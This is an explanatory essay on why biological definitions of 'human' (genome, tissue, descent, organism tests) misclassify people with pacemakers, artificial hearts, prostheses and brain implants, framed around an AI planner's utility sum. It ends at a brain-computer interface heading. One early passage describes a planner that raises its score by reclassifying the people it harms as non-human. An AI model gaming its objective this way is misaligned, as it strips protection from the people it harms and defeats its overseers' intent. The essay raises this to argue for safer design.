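# Why a purely biological definition of humans fails for people with implants, prosthetics and extended minds

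## What a biological definition of "human" says and where a planner uses it

A biological definition of "human" is a rule for deciding who is human from biological facts alone, such as a being's DNA, bodily tissue, parents or species. People seldom need such a rule because they recognise one another on sight, and institutions rely on the same recognition. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that an AI system named DABUS could not be the inventor on a patent. Gervais (2023), in *Not Quite Like Us?*, reports that the court relied on a Supreme Court precedent under which "individual" in a statute "ordinarily means a human being". Gervais, a legal scholar at Vanderbilt University, expects courts to find very few precedents that go further and distinguish humans from highly intelligent machines.

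A computer system that makes plans on people's behalf identifies humans by whatever rule its designers wrote or its training produced, rather than by shared habit. Biology seems the most objective source for such a rule, because a laboratory can sequence a genome and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the person. Cyborgs raise doubts about a biological rule. The word here means living humans with working technology built into the body or lastingly coupled to it, which includes a retired teacher with a pacemaker as well as the figures of science fiction. How the rule classifies such people depends on what it measures, and the importance of that classification depends on how the system uses it.

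### The planner and its sum

A planner is a system that predicts the results of possible actions, scores those results against an objective and picks the action with the best score. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes one design with two parts. A state estimator works out which possible world the system is probably in, and a utility function scores each one. The planner uses both to find the course of action with the highest expected score.

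The planner's sensor data has no "human" label. Petersen points out that possible worlds differ in far more detail than even a superintelligence could follow, so the planner has to compress them into the aspects that matter to its goals. "Human" is one such compression, and a planner may need it in its objective, its prohibitions and its choice of whom to obey.

A planner's objective can depend on the definition of "human". One of Petersen's examples is "do what humans would find most rewarding", where the planner has to infer what people would find rewarding from their behaviour, including what they say about themselves. The rule for who is human therefore determines both whose rewards the planner pursues and whose behaviour counts as evidence. If the rule misses someone, the planner does not pursue their rewards and learns nothing from their complaints about how they are treated.

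A planner instructed never to injure a human rejects every plan that would injure one, so it has to know which of the bodies in its path are human. Obedience raises the same problem. In a reply to Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter hoped for machines that "allow human owners to remain in control of the situation". Wei Dai asked what "remain in control" could mean when the machine itself influences its owners' options. The phrase "human owners" also needs a rule, because a machine that obeys only humans must first decide whether the person giving the order is human.

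In its simplest form, the score *S* of a plan *p* is

$$S(p)=\sum_i h(i)\,e_i(p)$$

The sum runs over all the beings *i* in the planner's model of the world. $e_i(p)$ is the plan's effect on being *i*, positive if *i* ends up better off and negative if worse off, and $h(i)$ is 1 if *i* is human and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out uncertainty, fairness between people and the interests of animals, among other things, but it isolates the part that depends on the definition of "human".

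Suppose the rule gives some being *k* the value 0. Its term is then $0 \times e_k(p)$, which is 0 whatever the plan does to *k*. Now take two plans, *p* and *q*, that affect everyone else identically and differ only in what happens to *k*. The difference between their scores is

$$S(p)-S(q)=h(k)\,\bigl(e_k(p)-e_k(q)\bigr)=0$$

so the planner is indifferent between them, even if *p* cures *k* and *q* kills *k*. If *q* also makes some recognised human better off, by however little, the planner strictly prefers *q*. The sum gives no reward for hurting *k*. It just puts no price on it. *k* may still matter indirectly, in the way that a dog matters to a planner that counts only humans, because the owner's grief shows up in the owner's own term. A being with nobody to grieve for it lacks even that protection. The prohibition has the same gap: if the filter looks only for injuries to beings with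 $h(i)=1$, injuries to *k* never trigger it.

A designer could let *h* take values between 0 and 1 instead of making it all or nothing. Gervais raises a similar question in law, asking whether the status of a natural person, the legal term for an individual human, is all or nothing or whether there are degrees of humanness. Intermediate values would make the drop in weight at the boundary less abrupt, but this hardly seems an improvement for the people concerned. Someone would have to decide what fraction of a person a given cyborg is, and a person with $h=0.5$ would have to suffer twice as much for the planner to give the suffering the same weight.

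A designer could instead leave the rule open and let the planner learn it. Petersen argues that the line is thin between learning abstractions that help to achieve a goal and learning abstractions that make it look as though the goal is being achieved. He doesn't apply this to the word "human", but it is a reason for unease about letting the planner learn the rule. In the formula, if a plan harms *k*, then $e_k(p)$ is negative, and changing $h(k)$ from 1 to 0 raises the score. A planner that controls *h* could therefore raise its score by reclassifying the people it harms as non-human. This seems to be the best practical argument for a standard outside the planner's control, and biology is the obvious candidate.

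### Who counts, and what belongs to them

Facts about bodies enter the formula in two places. The factor $h(i)$ specifies who counts as human (the membership question). The effect $e_i(p)$ depends on which matter and processes belong to a given person (the boundary question).

Gervais imagines a cyborg soldier who claims protection under the Geneva Convention. Whether the soldier is human is a membership question. Suppose everyone agrees that the soldier is human, and a guard disables the soldier's powered leg. Whether the guard has injured a person or damaged equipment is a boundary question. Gervais treats an artificial limb as an "exogenous component", a term he takes from the anthropologist Amber Case, and reasons that because the limb comes from outside, the core entity is the human soldier. This counts the soldier as human but places the leg outside the person, which the soldier might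 well dispute. Gervais finds the case harder when the device connects more closely to the soldier's cognitive functions.

A membership rule can leave out a being that should count (under-inclusion) or count a thing that should not (over-inclusion). If the rule leaves out a being, the formula gives no weight to harm to that being. If a planner gave $h=1$ to a shop-window dummy, it would weigh the dummy's comfort against a person's.

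Under-inclusion has a long history. Forlano, in *Exploring the Boundaries of Humans and Machines*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, writes that Western humanism dehumanised women and Black, disabled and indigenous people for hundreds of years, and that human-centred AI still works with a picture of "the human" that is typically white, male and able-bodied. Gervais likewise recalls the treatment of slaves and the denial of the vote to women. Any reasonable biological test, honestly applied, would have counted all of these people as human, which is a large part of the appeal of a biological definition. But such a definition risks excluding people whose bodies contain, or depend on, something that isn't biological. Many of them are disabled, so they overlap with one of the groups that Forlano describes.

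### Four biological tests

"Biological definition" covers several different rules. Four of them are worth keeping apart.

| Test | A being is human if | An ordinary case it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Genome test | its DNA lies within a set distance of reference human genomes | Two strangers from different continents pass; a chimpanzee fails |
| Tissue test | at least a set share of its body is living human tissue | A shopper passes; the shop-window dummy fails |
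| Descent test | it descends from human parents | A baby born without legs passes |
| Organism test | it is a whole living organism of the species *Homo sapiens* | A kidney donor passes; the donated kidney fails |

The genome test classifies being *i* as human if $d(g_i,R)\le\delta$, where $g_i$ is the being's DNA, *R* is a collection of reference genomes, *d* is a measure of distance and *δ* is the cut-off. Someone has to choose *R*, *d* and *δ*. If the reference collection drew on only a few populations, for instance, ordinary people from other populations would measure closer to the cut-off.

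The tissue test divides the mass of living human tissue in a body by the mass of the whole body and counts the person as human if the result reaches a threshold. Anyone who uses the test therefore has to decide first what counts as part of the body. A coat plainly doesn't, but it is less clear whether an artificial hip does.

Under the descent test, a being is human if its parents were human. The same rule applies to the parents, so the test needs a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* puts the split between *Homo sapiens* and the rest of the hominin lineage at an estimated 150,000 years ago, but a planner could instead take the people alive on a particular date as human and work forwards. The test can ignore the state of a being's body, so the baby without legs passes it.

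In the organism test, "whole" has to mean living as an organism in its own right, not as part of one. If it meant "with nothing missing", the kidney donor would fail. This makes the test good at excluding organs, blood samples and severed fingers, even though they consist of human tissue and contain human DNA. But the test does little to explain what makes an organism a member of *Homo sapiens*. That has to come from the other tests or from whatever biologists mean by a species.

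### A proposal to define humans by their genes

A commenter on Wei Dai's post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed building a genetic definition of humans into an AI. MIRI is a research group whose plans, as Wei Dai understood them, led towards a small team building a "friendly" AI. Wei Dai worried that any such design would rest on many philosophical assumptions, some of which may then become fixed forever, even though philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problems. The commenter, writing in August 2014 or later, suggested relying on philosophy as little as possible and replacing "consciousness" with "far more definable goals", such as preserving *Homo sapiens* as a genetic species.

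The other side asked the commenter to define "human" and to say how many genes a person can exchange through gene therapy before leaving the species. The commenter gave no number, but said that biologists classify species quite often and disagree far less than philosophers do. The other side replied that gene therapy had let grown monkeys perceive an additional colour, and that restoring the body's own production of vitamin C might be good for humans. They added that some people already had implants that let them perceive magnetic fields, and that in 10,000 years humans might share less DNA with the people of today than Neanderthals do.

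These are forum comments without citations, and some of the cases are weaker than others. An implant that senses magnetic fields doesn't change the genome, so the genome test still classifies its owner correctly. The question about gene therapy is a stronger objection, because answering it requires a value for *δ*, and taxonomy doesn't supply one. Taxonomists mostly classify populations, so they have had little reason to say how much alteration would remove an individual from the species.

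The proposal also replaces the planner's sum, which is about individuals, with the goal of preserving a species, which is about a population. A planner could preserve *Homo sapiens* while letting most living humans die, as long as enough remained to breed.

Later in the exchange the commenter granted that the welfare of other species should count too, with human genetics as the starting point for setting priorities, since otherwise the AI might end up "governing a planet of plankton". Within a few comments, this brought the discussion back to consciousness, the concept the commenter had hoped to avoid. The reply was that plankton lacks what people consider consciousness, and that the goal included consciousness for that reason.

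### Whether a species has an essence

Most biologists and philosophers of biology doubt that a species has a defining essence. That is a problem for the genome test, and for the commenter's assumption that biology provides a firm basis for defining "human".

An essence is a property that is necessary and sufficient for being a certain kind of thing, lies inside the thing itself, and explains the features by which people recognise it. For gold, that property is having atomic number 79. Every atom of gold has it, nothing else does, and it explains why gold is yellow. The genome test appears to offer such a property for humans. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species notes that biologists have had a hard time finding traits that occur in all and only the members of a species, and that even Linnaeus, who believed in essences, could not find them.

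David Hull (1986), in *On Human Nature*, argued that *Homo sapiens* is very unlikely to be characterised by any set of invariable traits, so the failure to find one is not just a result of incomplete research. Species evolve, largely through natural selection, and selection requires variation. Variation in genes and visible traits is therefore essential to every species, including ours. Hull allowed that all humans might share some set of traits at this moment, but this would be largely an evolutionary accident, and an ethics based on it would rest on historical happenstance.

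The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that any inner property is necessary or sufficient for being human. People can lack legs, internal organs or the capacity for language and still be biologically human, and different networks of genes can produce the same trait, so a universal trait needn't indicate a universal gene. A shared property is also unlikely to be sufficient, because related species inherit genes from common ancestors and unrelated species can evolve the same feature separately. Language use may come close to distinguishing humans from other animals on Earth, but it fails as a requirement because newborns are human and can't use language.

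Michael Ghiselin's *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) proposed an account of species that doesn't need an essence. It treats a species as an individual rather than a class of similar things, in the logical sense in which, to use Ghiselin's comparison, a particular company is an individual. On this view "*Homo sapiens*" is a proper name. The species has no defining properties and no instances, and single organisms are parts of it, not members. Similarly, a woman belongs to a firm because of how she is connected to it, not because she resembles its other employees. Brigandt's *Biological Species* describes this view as still dominant, at least among biologists. The main alternative treats a species as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, which requires a revised notion of essence.

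For organisms, the relevant connection is reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of human nature, the key condition for belonging to *Homo sapiens* is having been born of members of the species through sexual reproduction. A perfect physical copy of a human that arose by chance on a distant planet would therefore not belong to the species, although an atom of gold that arose by chance would still be gold. Hull had earlier suggested that a synthetic being made by scientists might also qualify by producing offspring with ordinary humans, but the strict descent test would exclude it.

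The doubts about essences count against the genome test as an account of what makes someone human. They count in a similar way against the tissue test, which also relies on what is inside the body. The descent test holds up fairly well because it is close to what most philosophers of biology would say, and the organism test can use descent to determine which species an organism belongs to.

Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, rejects the consensus and holds that a species has an essence that is at least partly an inner and mostly genetic property. He argues that something inside tigers has to explain why generalisations about tigers are true, and why calling an animal a tiger explains anything about it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biological Essentialism*, a review of his later book, contrasts this with the more common view that members of a species share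 only a family resemblance, in which each has many features in common with most of the others but no feature is common to all. If Devitt is right, the genome test at least measures something that matters. The test could still be wrong, because an essence that is only partly genetic leaves room for other conditions, and the existence of such an essence doesn't determine where to put the cut-off.

A defender of biological rules can answer more simply that a rule can work well without naming an essence. A country can set its voting age at eighteen although nobody believes that adulthood begins on that exact day. Similarly, the planner needs a rule that sorts actual beings correctly, and a genome test with a sensible threshold would easily separate living people from living chimpanzees, whatever the metaphysics of species turns out to be. Hull's argument doesn't refute this answer, because he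 conceded that humans might all share certain traits at present, and a rule can use those traits even if humans share them by accident.

That seems right, but the defender must also show that the rule will keep working. The defence relies on human DNA, human tissue, human parents and a whole living organism occurring together in one body. They have done so for nearly everyone who has ever lived, so it has hardly mattered which of them a rule measured. But this is a coincidence, and the rule is reliable only while it lasts. A planner makes decisions about the future, including a future that its own plans help bring about. Its mistakes can also be more serious than those of a voting age, which misjudges some seventeen-year-olds and makes them wait a year, whereas a mistaken 0 in the planner's sum gives a person's life no direct weight.

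## Heart devices and artificial limbs

For decades, surgeons have given people implants that leave them with some of these features but not others. A woman with an artificial heart has human DNA and human parents and lives as a whole organism, but her heart is made of plastic and metal. Her case bears on the membership question, because a definition based on tissue might exclude her. It also raises the boundary question of whether the heart is part of her or a machine she uses.

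### The origin of the word "cyborg"

Clynes and Kline coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), an article about how astronauts might survive very long voyages. The word joins the beginnings of "cybernetic", which refers to the study of control and feedback, and "organism". They thought it dangerous for astronauts to carry a bubble of Earth's atmosphere with them, and compared this to a fish taking a little water along to live on land. They argued that it would be better to adapt the astronaut.

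Their proposal builds on homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry steady without conscious effort. A cyborg adds outside components to that system. In one example, a device senses an astronaut's blood pressure and compares it with a reference value chosen for conditions in space. It then releases a drug to raise or lower the pressure, depending on the difference, without the astronaut having to notice.

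Part of such a system already existed. Researchers had implanted small pumps under the skin of rats to release a drug slowly and continuously, and the article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with a pump inside it. An earlier pump of this kind weighed 15 grams, a considerable load for a rat.

Clynes and Kline wanted to adapt people "without alteration of heredity", so their cyborg would keep its DNA and pass it on as before. They also assumed that the astronaut would still be a man, and they intended the machinery to leave him free to explore, create, think and feel. Michałowska (2022) notes in the introduction to *Crossing the Border of Humanity*, the proceedings of a conference on cyborgs, that philosophical accounts instead tend to define the cyborg simply as not human. Michałowska rejects that definition as inadequate in a world where cyborgs already live among us, and Clynes and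 Kline's article does not support it either.

The 1960 definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the device to regulate the body without the user's conscious control. A defibrillator that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and corrects it fits well. A device that only records the rhythm doesn't fit, and neither does an artificial hand that its owner opens and closes on purpose.

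### Devices that record, regulate and replace

An implantable heart monitor only records the heart's electrical activity. A doctor inserts it under the skin of the chest through a small cut, and nothing enters the heart. The monitor stores or transmits any abnormal rhythms, which is useful for a patient who faints every few months and never during an appointment. If the monitor stops, the heart continues as before, but the doctor gets no new recordings.

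To implant a pacemaker or defibrillator, a surgeon usually places a battery and circuit under the skin below the collarbone and runs one or more wires through a vein into the heart. When the natural beat comes too late, a pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse that makes the heart muscle contract. A defibrillator detects dangerously fast or chaotic rhythms and delivers a shock to end them. *Patients' Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*, a survey of German patients, dates the first pacemaker implant to 1958. The word "cyborg" was coined two years later. German doctors now implant about 75,000 new pacemakers a year, and about two thirds of the patients are 70 or older.

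If a defibrillator fails, nothing happens until the next dangerous rhythm, which may then be fatal. Pacemaker failure has more varied effects, which *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (Portig, Hofacker and colleagues, 2024) describes. Patients with a fault in the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker, may faint or become breathless and tired without the device, but their condition isn't life-threatening. Patients with a severe block between the upper and lower chambers of the heart may die suddenly.

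Some patients are pacemaker-dependent. Portig and colleagues count patients as dependent if their heart shows no rhythm of its own of at least 30 beats a minute when a doctor turns the pacemaker down for ten seconds or briefly suspends it. They cite a study in which 131 of 802 patients, or 16%, were dependent. If a dependent patient's pacemaker stops, a slow backup rhythm normally starts, but the patient may die or suffer brain damage before it does.

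A total artificial heart replaces the heart's pumping chambers. The most widely used model, made by SynCardia, replaces both ventricles and all four valves, according to its parent company, Picard Medical (2026). Tubes run from the patient's chest to a machine in a backpack (ABC7, *Cook surviving on artificial heart saved with donor heart*, 2026). If the pump stops, no natural ventricle can take over, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restores the flow.

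The cook in ABC7's report was a 37-year-old father in California. Fernandez (2026) reports in *First UCSF Health Patient to Move from Total Artificial Heart to Transplant* that the cook received a donor heart a few months after the artificial one. He told ABC7 that he had been scared to death because he "didn't have a heart for months". He also had to be careful around his toddler, who wanted to press the buttons on the machine.

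Most patients receive an artificial heart as a bridge to a transplant, but some live with one for years. The longest survival on record is that of a patient in Belgrade who received a SynCardia heart on 9 December 2017, at age 46 according to the company, and was still alive more than 2,900 days later. That figure comes from *Picard Celebrates Patient Living a World-Record of Over Eight Years* (2025), a press release from Picard Medical, which has an obvious interest in the result.

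The case is also far from typical. According to the same release, the five patients with the longest support all came from one Belgrade hospital, and a surgeon who treated the Californian patient told ABC7 that his own longest case had lasted a little over two years. Another patient received a donor heart in February 2026 after 1,636 days on the SynCardia device. A newer titanium heart made by BiVACOR, which uses magnetic levitation (The New Daily, 2025), kept an Australian man alive for 105 days. This was a record only for that design, although news reports called it a world record.

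### Switching off a pacemaker

Cardiologists have had to take a position on whether an implanted device is part of the patient, because some patients ask to have theirs turned off. Suppose a dying man depends on his pacemaker and believes it is keeping him alive to no purpose. If the pacemaker is a treatment, he can refuse it, as he could refuse dialysis or a ventilator. But if it has become part of him, turning it off seems closer to stopping his heart.

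American cardiologists regard an implanted heart device as a treatment. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) sets out the Heart Rhythm Society's position. As Portig and colleagues summarise it, deactivation is ethically and legally permissible even when the patient isn't terminally ill. The society reaffirmed the document in 2023. According to the equivalent European statement, which concentrates on defibrillators, Europeans agree less about pacemakers.

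Deciding to turn off a defibrillator is easier than deciding to turn off a pacemaker. A defibrillator may give a dying person a series of painful shocks, and turning it off doesn't cause death at once. Patients usually can't feel pacing, so they have less to gain from stopping it. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* points out that dying patients with both functions in one device generally need only the defibrillator switched off, because the failing heart eventually stops responding to the pacemaker.

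The opposing view begins with transplants. Nobody who objects to euthanasia would let a doctor "deactivate" a transplanted heart by injecting a drug that stops it, even though that heart is also a medical intervention from outside the body. *Within You / Without You* (Sulmasy, 2007) discusses Paola and Walker's explanation, which borrows the idea of a fixture from property law. A fixture is an object, such as a built-in bath, that becomes part of a building once installed. Paola and Walker called a technology that has become part of a person a "biofixture". A transplanted heart would be a biofixture, and a defibrillator would be only partly one.

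Sulmasy, a physician and ethicist, wanted a more exact test. On his account, killing means creating a new lethal condition in someone with the intention of causing death, while allowing to die means withholding or removing treatment for a fatal condition the person already has. For a device, the distinction then depends on whether it is a treatment for the patient's body or a part of it.

Whether something is inside the body doesn't settle whether it is part of the person. Sulmasy compares a hormone implant for prostate cancer, which lies under the skin, with a skin graft after a severe burn, which lies on the surface. A doctor should remove the implant if the patient finds it too unpleasant. Most surgeons would refuse to remove the graft, because the patient would die of infection and the surgeons would feel they had mutilated or killed her. The length of use doesn't settle the question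 either, since a polio patient who has used a ventilator for thirty years may still ask to stop.

In his own proposal, Sulmasy distinguishes therapies that nudge the body back towards its normal state from therapies that take over a function the body has lost. He holds that a defibrillator only nudges, so it is never part of the patient. The second kind of therapy can be a substitute or a replacement. A replacement restores the function roughly as the healthy body performed it and participates in the unity of the organism. Dialysis and insulin injections are substitutes, while transplanted kidneys and transplanted insulin-producing cells are replacements. A doctor who poisoned the transplanted insulin-producing cells would therefore be doing the same thing as a doctor who destroyed a healthy person's own.

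He lists six further signs of a replacement:

- it responds to changes in the body or its surroundings
- it grows or repairs itself
- it needs no outside source of energy or supplies
- it needs no outside control by an expert
- the immune system accepts it
- it is physically integrated into the body

Sulmasy says that a pacemaker takes over a lost function, but not whether it is a substitute or a replacement. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2019) thinks he treats it as a replacement, which would make turning it off killing, and argues against that classification. The patient's own heart still has to pump the blood, and it usually goes on beating without the device, though badly. The six signs mostly support the Center, because a pacemaker can't grow or repair itself, its battery runs down, and a specialist needs the manufacturer's equipment to reprogram it.

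Heart pumps are harder to classify. *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?* places pumps that support the left ventricle in a grey zone. Such a pump helps the ventricle at first but may become the only thing that keeps the heart working.

Sulmasy's supporting signs are biased toward living tissue, which does well on growth, self-repair and acceptance by the immune system, while machines do badly or fail entirely. Picard Medical says it is developing a fully implantable artificial heart. If a later version adjusted to exertion and ran for decades without attention, it would still do worse on Sulmasy's list than a donor heart, even if the patient noticed no difference. His main criterion, that the device performs the lost function in much the same way, does not have this bias, but the supporting signs reintroduce something like the tissue test, this time to decide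 which matter belongs to a person.

Few cardiologists seem to refuse a patient's request to turn off a pacemaker because they regard it as part of the body. Portig and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 288 hospital cardiology departments in Germany and received 247 completed forms from 137 of them. Of the respondents, 84% thought it possible and right in principle to honour such a request. Among those who would not, 31 feared legal consequences, 21 gave reasons of conscience, and one said that the pacemaker was an integral part of the patient's body.

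The questionnaire also described three patients who were completely dependent on a pacemaker. Each had asked in advance for someone to turn it off and understood the consequences.

| Patient | Respondents who would deactivate the pacemaker |
|---|---|
| An 85-year-old with hours or a few days to live | 61% |
| A 60-year-old with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| A 75-year-old with no serious illness apart from the heart block | 14% |

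The physical relation between patient and device was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the fall from 61% to 14%. The doctors considered how much life the patient would lose, and they feared causing distress or breaking the law. This suggests that clinicians can reach most of their decisions without settling whether a pacemaker is part of the patient. It doesn't prove that the pacemaker isn't, because the respondents came from fewer than half of the departments, and a doctor who was willing to switch the device off might also have thought of it as part of the body.

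A planner could do much the same when it scores outcomes. If a plan stops someone's pacemaker and the person dies, the death belongs in $e_i(p)$ whether the device was equipment or an organ. The distinction matters more for prohibitions. A planner that must never injure a human but may manage medical equipment has to classify a pacemaker as part of the human or as equipment. Consent matters more than how the device is classified. The doctors in this dispute disagree about patients who ask for deactivation, but none of their arguments would justify switching off the pacemaker of a patient who wants to live.

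### How an artificial limb works

A modern artificial limb can be anchored directly in its wearer's bone, though most wearers still use a socket, a rigid cup that fits over the stump and often chafes. To anchor a limb, a surgeon fixes a titanium implant inside the remaining bone. The bone grows onto the metal, and the wearer clips the limb onto a connector that passes out through the skin. The skeleton then carries the load, and wearers can often feel the ground through the bone. But the connector leaves a permanent opening in the skin, where infection can enter.

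Control is the harder problem, especially for arms. When someone tries to close a missing hand, the brain still sends the command along the old nerve, but the muscles that used to carry it out are gone. In targeted muscle reinnervation, surgeons connect the cut nerve to a spare muscle nearby, such as part of the chest muscle after the loss of a whole arm. The nerve grows into the muscle over some months, and trying to close the hand then makes that muscle contract. This amplifies the signal, because the muscle's electrical activity is much stronger than the nerve's. Electrodes on the skin or in the muscle pick up the activity, software matches the pattern to an intended movement, and motors in the prosthetic hand carry it out.

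A different operation restores some of the sense of position. Muscles in an intact leg work in pairs. When the calf contracts, the muscle on the front of the shin stretches, and the brain uses signals from both to work out the angle of the foot. An ordinary amputation separates the pair, but surgeons can instead join the two muscles in the stump so that one stretches when the other contracts, which lets the patient feel the missing ankle bend.

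Touch requires a signal in the opposite direction, from the prosthesis to the body. Sensors in an artificial fingertip control small electric currents in electrodes around or inside a nerve in the stump. Because that nerve once served the hand, the wearer feels the current as something touching the missing fingers. Many artificial limbs have none of these features. Many artificial legs adjust the knee using sensors in the leg itself, and the simplest legs have no electronics.

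Wearers differ in whether the limb feels like part of them, and researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire. Wearers rate statements such as "the prosthesis feels like my own leg" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A careful questionnaire also includes statements that wearers have no reason to accept, to identify people who agree with everything. In less direct tests, researchers ask the wearer to point, without looking, to where the hand seems to be, or measure how much the wearer's skin sweats when an experimenter threatens the artificial hand.

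These methods draw heavily on the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a volunteer's real hand, places a rubber one in view and strokes both at the same time. Within minutes, many volunteers feel as if the rubber hand were their own. The rubber hand is not part of the volunteer's body, so a feeling of ownership isn't enough to make something part of a person. The feeling isn't necessary either, since some stroke patients deny that their own arm belongs to them, yet breaking it would still injure them. Ownership ratings are better evidence of how much losing an artificial limb would hurt its wearer, which a planner also needs to know.

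### The tissue test in numbers

With *L* for the mass of living human tissue, *A* for the mass of the artificial parts that count as belonging to the body and *τ* for the threshold, a person passes the tissue test if

$$\frac{L}{L+A}\ge\tau$$

A person who weighs 70 kg and loses both legs at the hip has about 47.6 kg left, since a common estimate in biomechanics puts a whole leg at about 16% of body mass, or 11.2 kg here. Two artificial legs of 4 kg each bring the total to 55.6 kg, of which 14% is artificial and 86% is living tissue. This person would fail even a definition that required a human to be only 90% living tissue by mass.

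Few people lose the entire leg, so the table covers more common amputations. It assumes that the lower leg and foot make up 6% of body mass and the thigh 10%. The device weights are also assumptions, chosen for simplicity.

| A person who weighed 70 kg, with | Living tissue | Artificial parts | Tissue share | At a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both legs lost at the hip, two 4 kg prostheses | 47.6 kg | 8 kg | 85.6% | not human |
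| both legs lost at mid-thigh, two 4 kg prostheses | 54.6 kg | 8 kg | 87.2% | not human |
| both legs lost at mid-thigh, two 3 kg prostheses | 54.6 kg | 6 kg | 90.1% | human |
| both legs lost below the knee, two 2 kg prostheses | 61.6 kg | 4 kg | 93.9% | human |
| an artificial heart that adds 1 kg and replaces 0.3 kg of tissue | 69.7 kg | 1 kg | 98.6% | human |
| a brain implant of 5 g | 70 kg | 0.005 kg | 99.99% | human |

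The two people with mid-thigh amputations differ only in the weight of their prosthetic legs. Under this definition, either could come to count as human by switching to a lighter pair, or stop counting as human by losing body weight. Anyone in the table who takes the legs off at night is 100% living tissue until they put them back on. The ranking also has little to do with how deeply the technology is involved in the person's life. An artificial heart keeps its owner alive but barely changes the percentage of living tissue, and a brain implant, which might affect how someone speaks or moves, changes it even less.

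Lowering the threshold to 50% would easily include everyone in the table, but it would also wrongly include a 100-kilogram machine containing 50 kilograms of cultured human muscle. The threshold has to be low enough to include people with heavy prostheses and high enough to exclude machines with some human tissue in them, and there is no biological reason to think that such a number exists.

A better repair would be to count only what the wearer can't take off. This would exclude clip-on legs and the backpack that drives an artificial heart from *A*, and the tissue test would classify nearly every living patient correctly. But it preserves the amputee's status by declaring that the legs are not part of the amputee. If the planner uses the same list of parts to decide what counts as an injury, it will protect the person but not the legs. If it uses a separate list for injuries, the tissue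 test doesn't determine what belongs on it.

The genome, descent and organism tests avoid the difficulty. A pacemaker or a titanium rod doesn't change a person's DNA or parentage, so the genome and descent tests give the same result before and after surgery.

A patient with an artificial heart still passes the organism test, because her lungs, gut, immune system and brain work together to keep one body alive. A critic might object that she depends on a machine for every heartbeat and so no longer lives as an organism in her own right. But people on ventilators depend on machines too, and everyone depends on air and food, so if dependence on something outside the body disqualified an organism, there would be no organisms. A planner might still misapply the test, for instance by checking for an ordinary electrical heartbeat, but that would be a fault in its detector rather than in the test.

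Three of the four biological tests therefore count all these people as human, so heart devices and artificial limbs are good evidence against only the fourth, the tissue test. When people have these devices, even a planner with a perfect rule for identifying humans would still have to determine which things it must treat as parts of those people.

### Property damage or injury

Lawyers already argue about whether an implanted device is property or part of a person. A device on a shelf is a product, and someone who breaks it has damaged property. Newcastle University, in a blog post about research on "everyday cyborgs", observes that property damage is harder to distinguish from assault once the device is inside a person who may need it to survive. Brookings points out in a paper on law and policy that the law gives rights to humans and none to machines, and doesn't recognise hybrids of the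 two.

In *Case Study*, Glenn (2012) describes a dispute in which she was one of the lawyers. Her client, whom she calls Mr Collins, was a 63-year-old veteran with no functional use of his legs or left arm and very little use of his right arm. He depended on a powered mobility device of about 450 pounds (204 kg) that the Department of Veterans Affairs had provided. It could recline when his blood pressure fell and kept him from slipping into a position in which he couldn't breathe. In October 2009 an airline broke it on a flight from Miami to San Juan. He waited eleven months for a replacement, mostly in bed, and developed pressure sores.

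The airline's claims adjuster first treated the case as a baggage claim and offered a free return ticket. The airline later accepted that its staff had been negligent, but argued that it had damaged his device and had not harmed him, as in a car accident when the owner isn't in the car. It offered $1,500. Glenn and her colleague replied that the device was a prosthesis that worked as his lower limbs and the muscles of his lower torso, so harm to it was harm to him. They showed the adjuster a video of how the device differed from an ordinary wheelchair, and told her they looked forward to testing their theory in court. The airline settled for $20,000.

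No court ruled on the argument, and the settlement is weak evidence that the airline accepted it. Mr Collins had been paying an extra $300 to $400 a week for people to run his errands, or roughly $14,000 to $19,000 over eleven months. A company that still considered the device property could have reached a similar figure by covering the expenses that breaking it had caused. Glenn herself suspects that the adjuster thought the lawyers "just insane enough" to take the case to a jury.

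The practical argument for calling the damage an injury is therefore weaker than it first appears. An airline can owe Mr Collins compensation for eleven months in bed without anyone deciding whether the device is part of his body. The adjuster was wrong to price the device and ignore what losing it did to him. A planner would make the same mistake if it counted Mr Collins as human ($h(i)=1$) but entered only the repair bill for $e_i(p)$.

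The classification matters more when someone damages a device deliberately, or when a rule forbids injury outright. If a guard removes a prisoner's powered leg, as in Gervais's example of the cyborg soldier, the leg's price is irrelevant. A rule against injuring people protects the soldier only if it covers the leg, or at least covers taking away someone's ability to walk. The second wording seems better because it also protects Mr Collins in his chair, without requiring anyone to decide that the 204 kg machine is part of his body.

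Glenn wants to go further, and she looks for a precedent in shipping law. In a 1922 case about a rebuilt steamer, the *Jack-O-Lantern*, the US Supreme Court held that the vessel kept its identity because its hull and skeleton remained. She suggests that a person could likewise keep their identity if almost everything except a skeleton and shell were replaced. But this analogy places a person's identity in the bones and skin, so a man who had lost his brain and kept his skeleton would still count as the same man.

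Her claim that the mobility device is an extension of Mr Collins would win him protection for it, but would also mean that he no longer counts as human under the tissue test. With a threshold of 90%, artificial parts may weigh at most one ninth as much as the living tissue. If the device counts as part of his body, he passes only if the rest of him weighs more than 1.8 tonnes.

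## Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Like a pacemaker, an implanted BCI barely changes how a person does on the four biological tests. BCIs mainly complicate the boundary question, because it now has to cover processes as well as matter. A man with an artificial leg is clearly the one walking, but when software assembles a sentence from faint electrical signals, a planner that takes instructions from the user has to determine whose sentence it is.

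### From an electrode to a sentence

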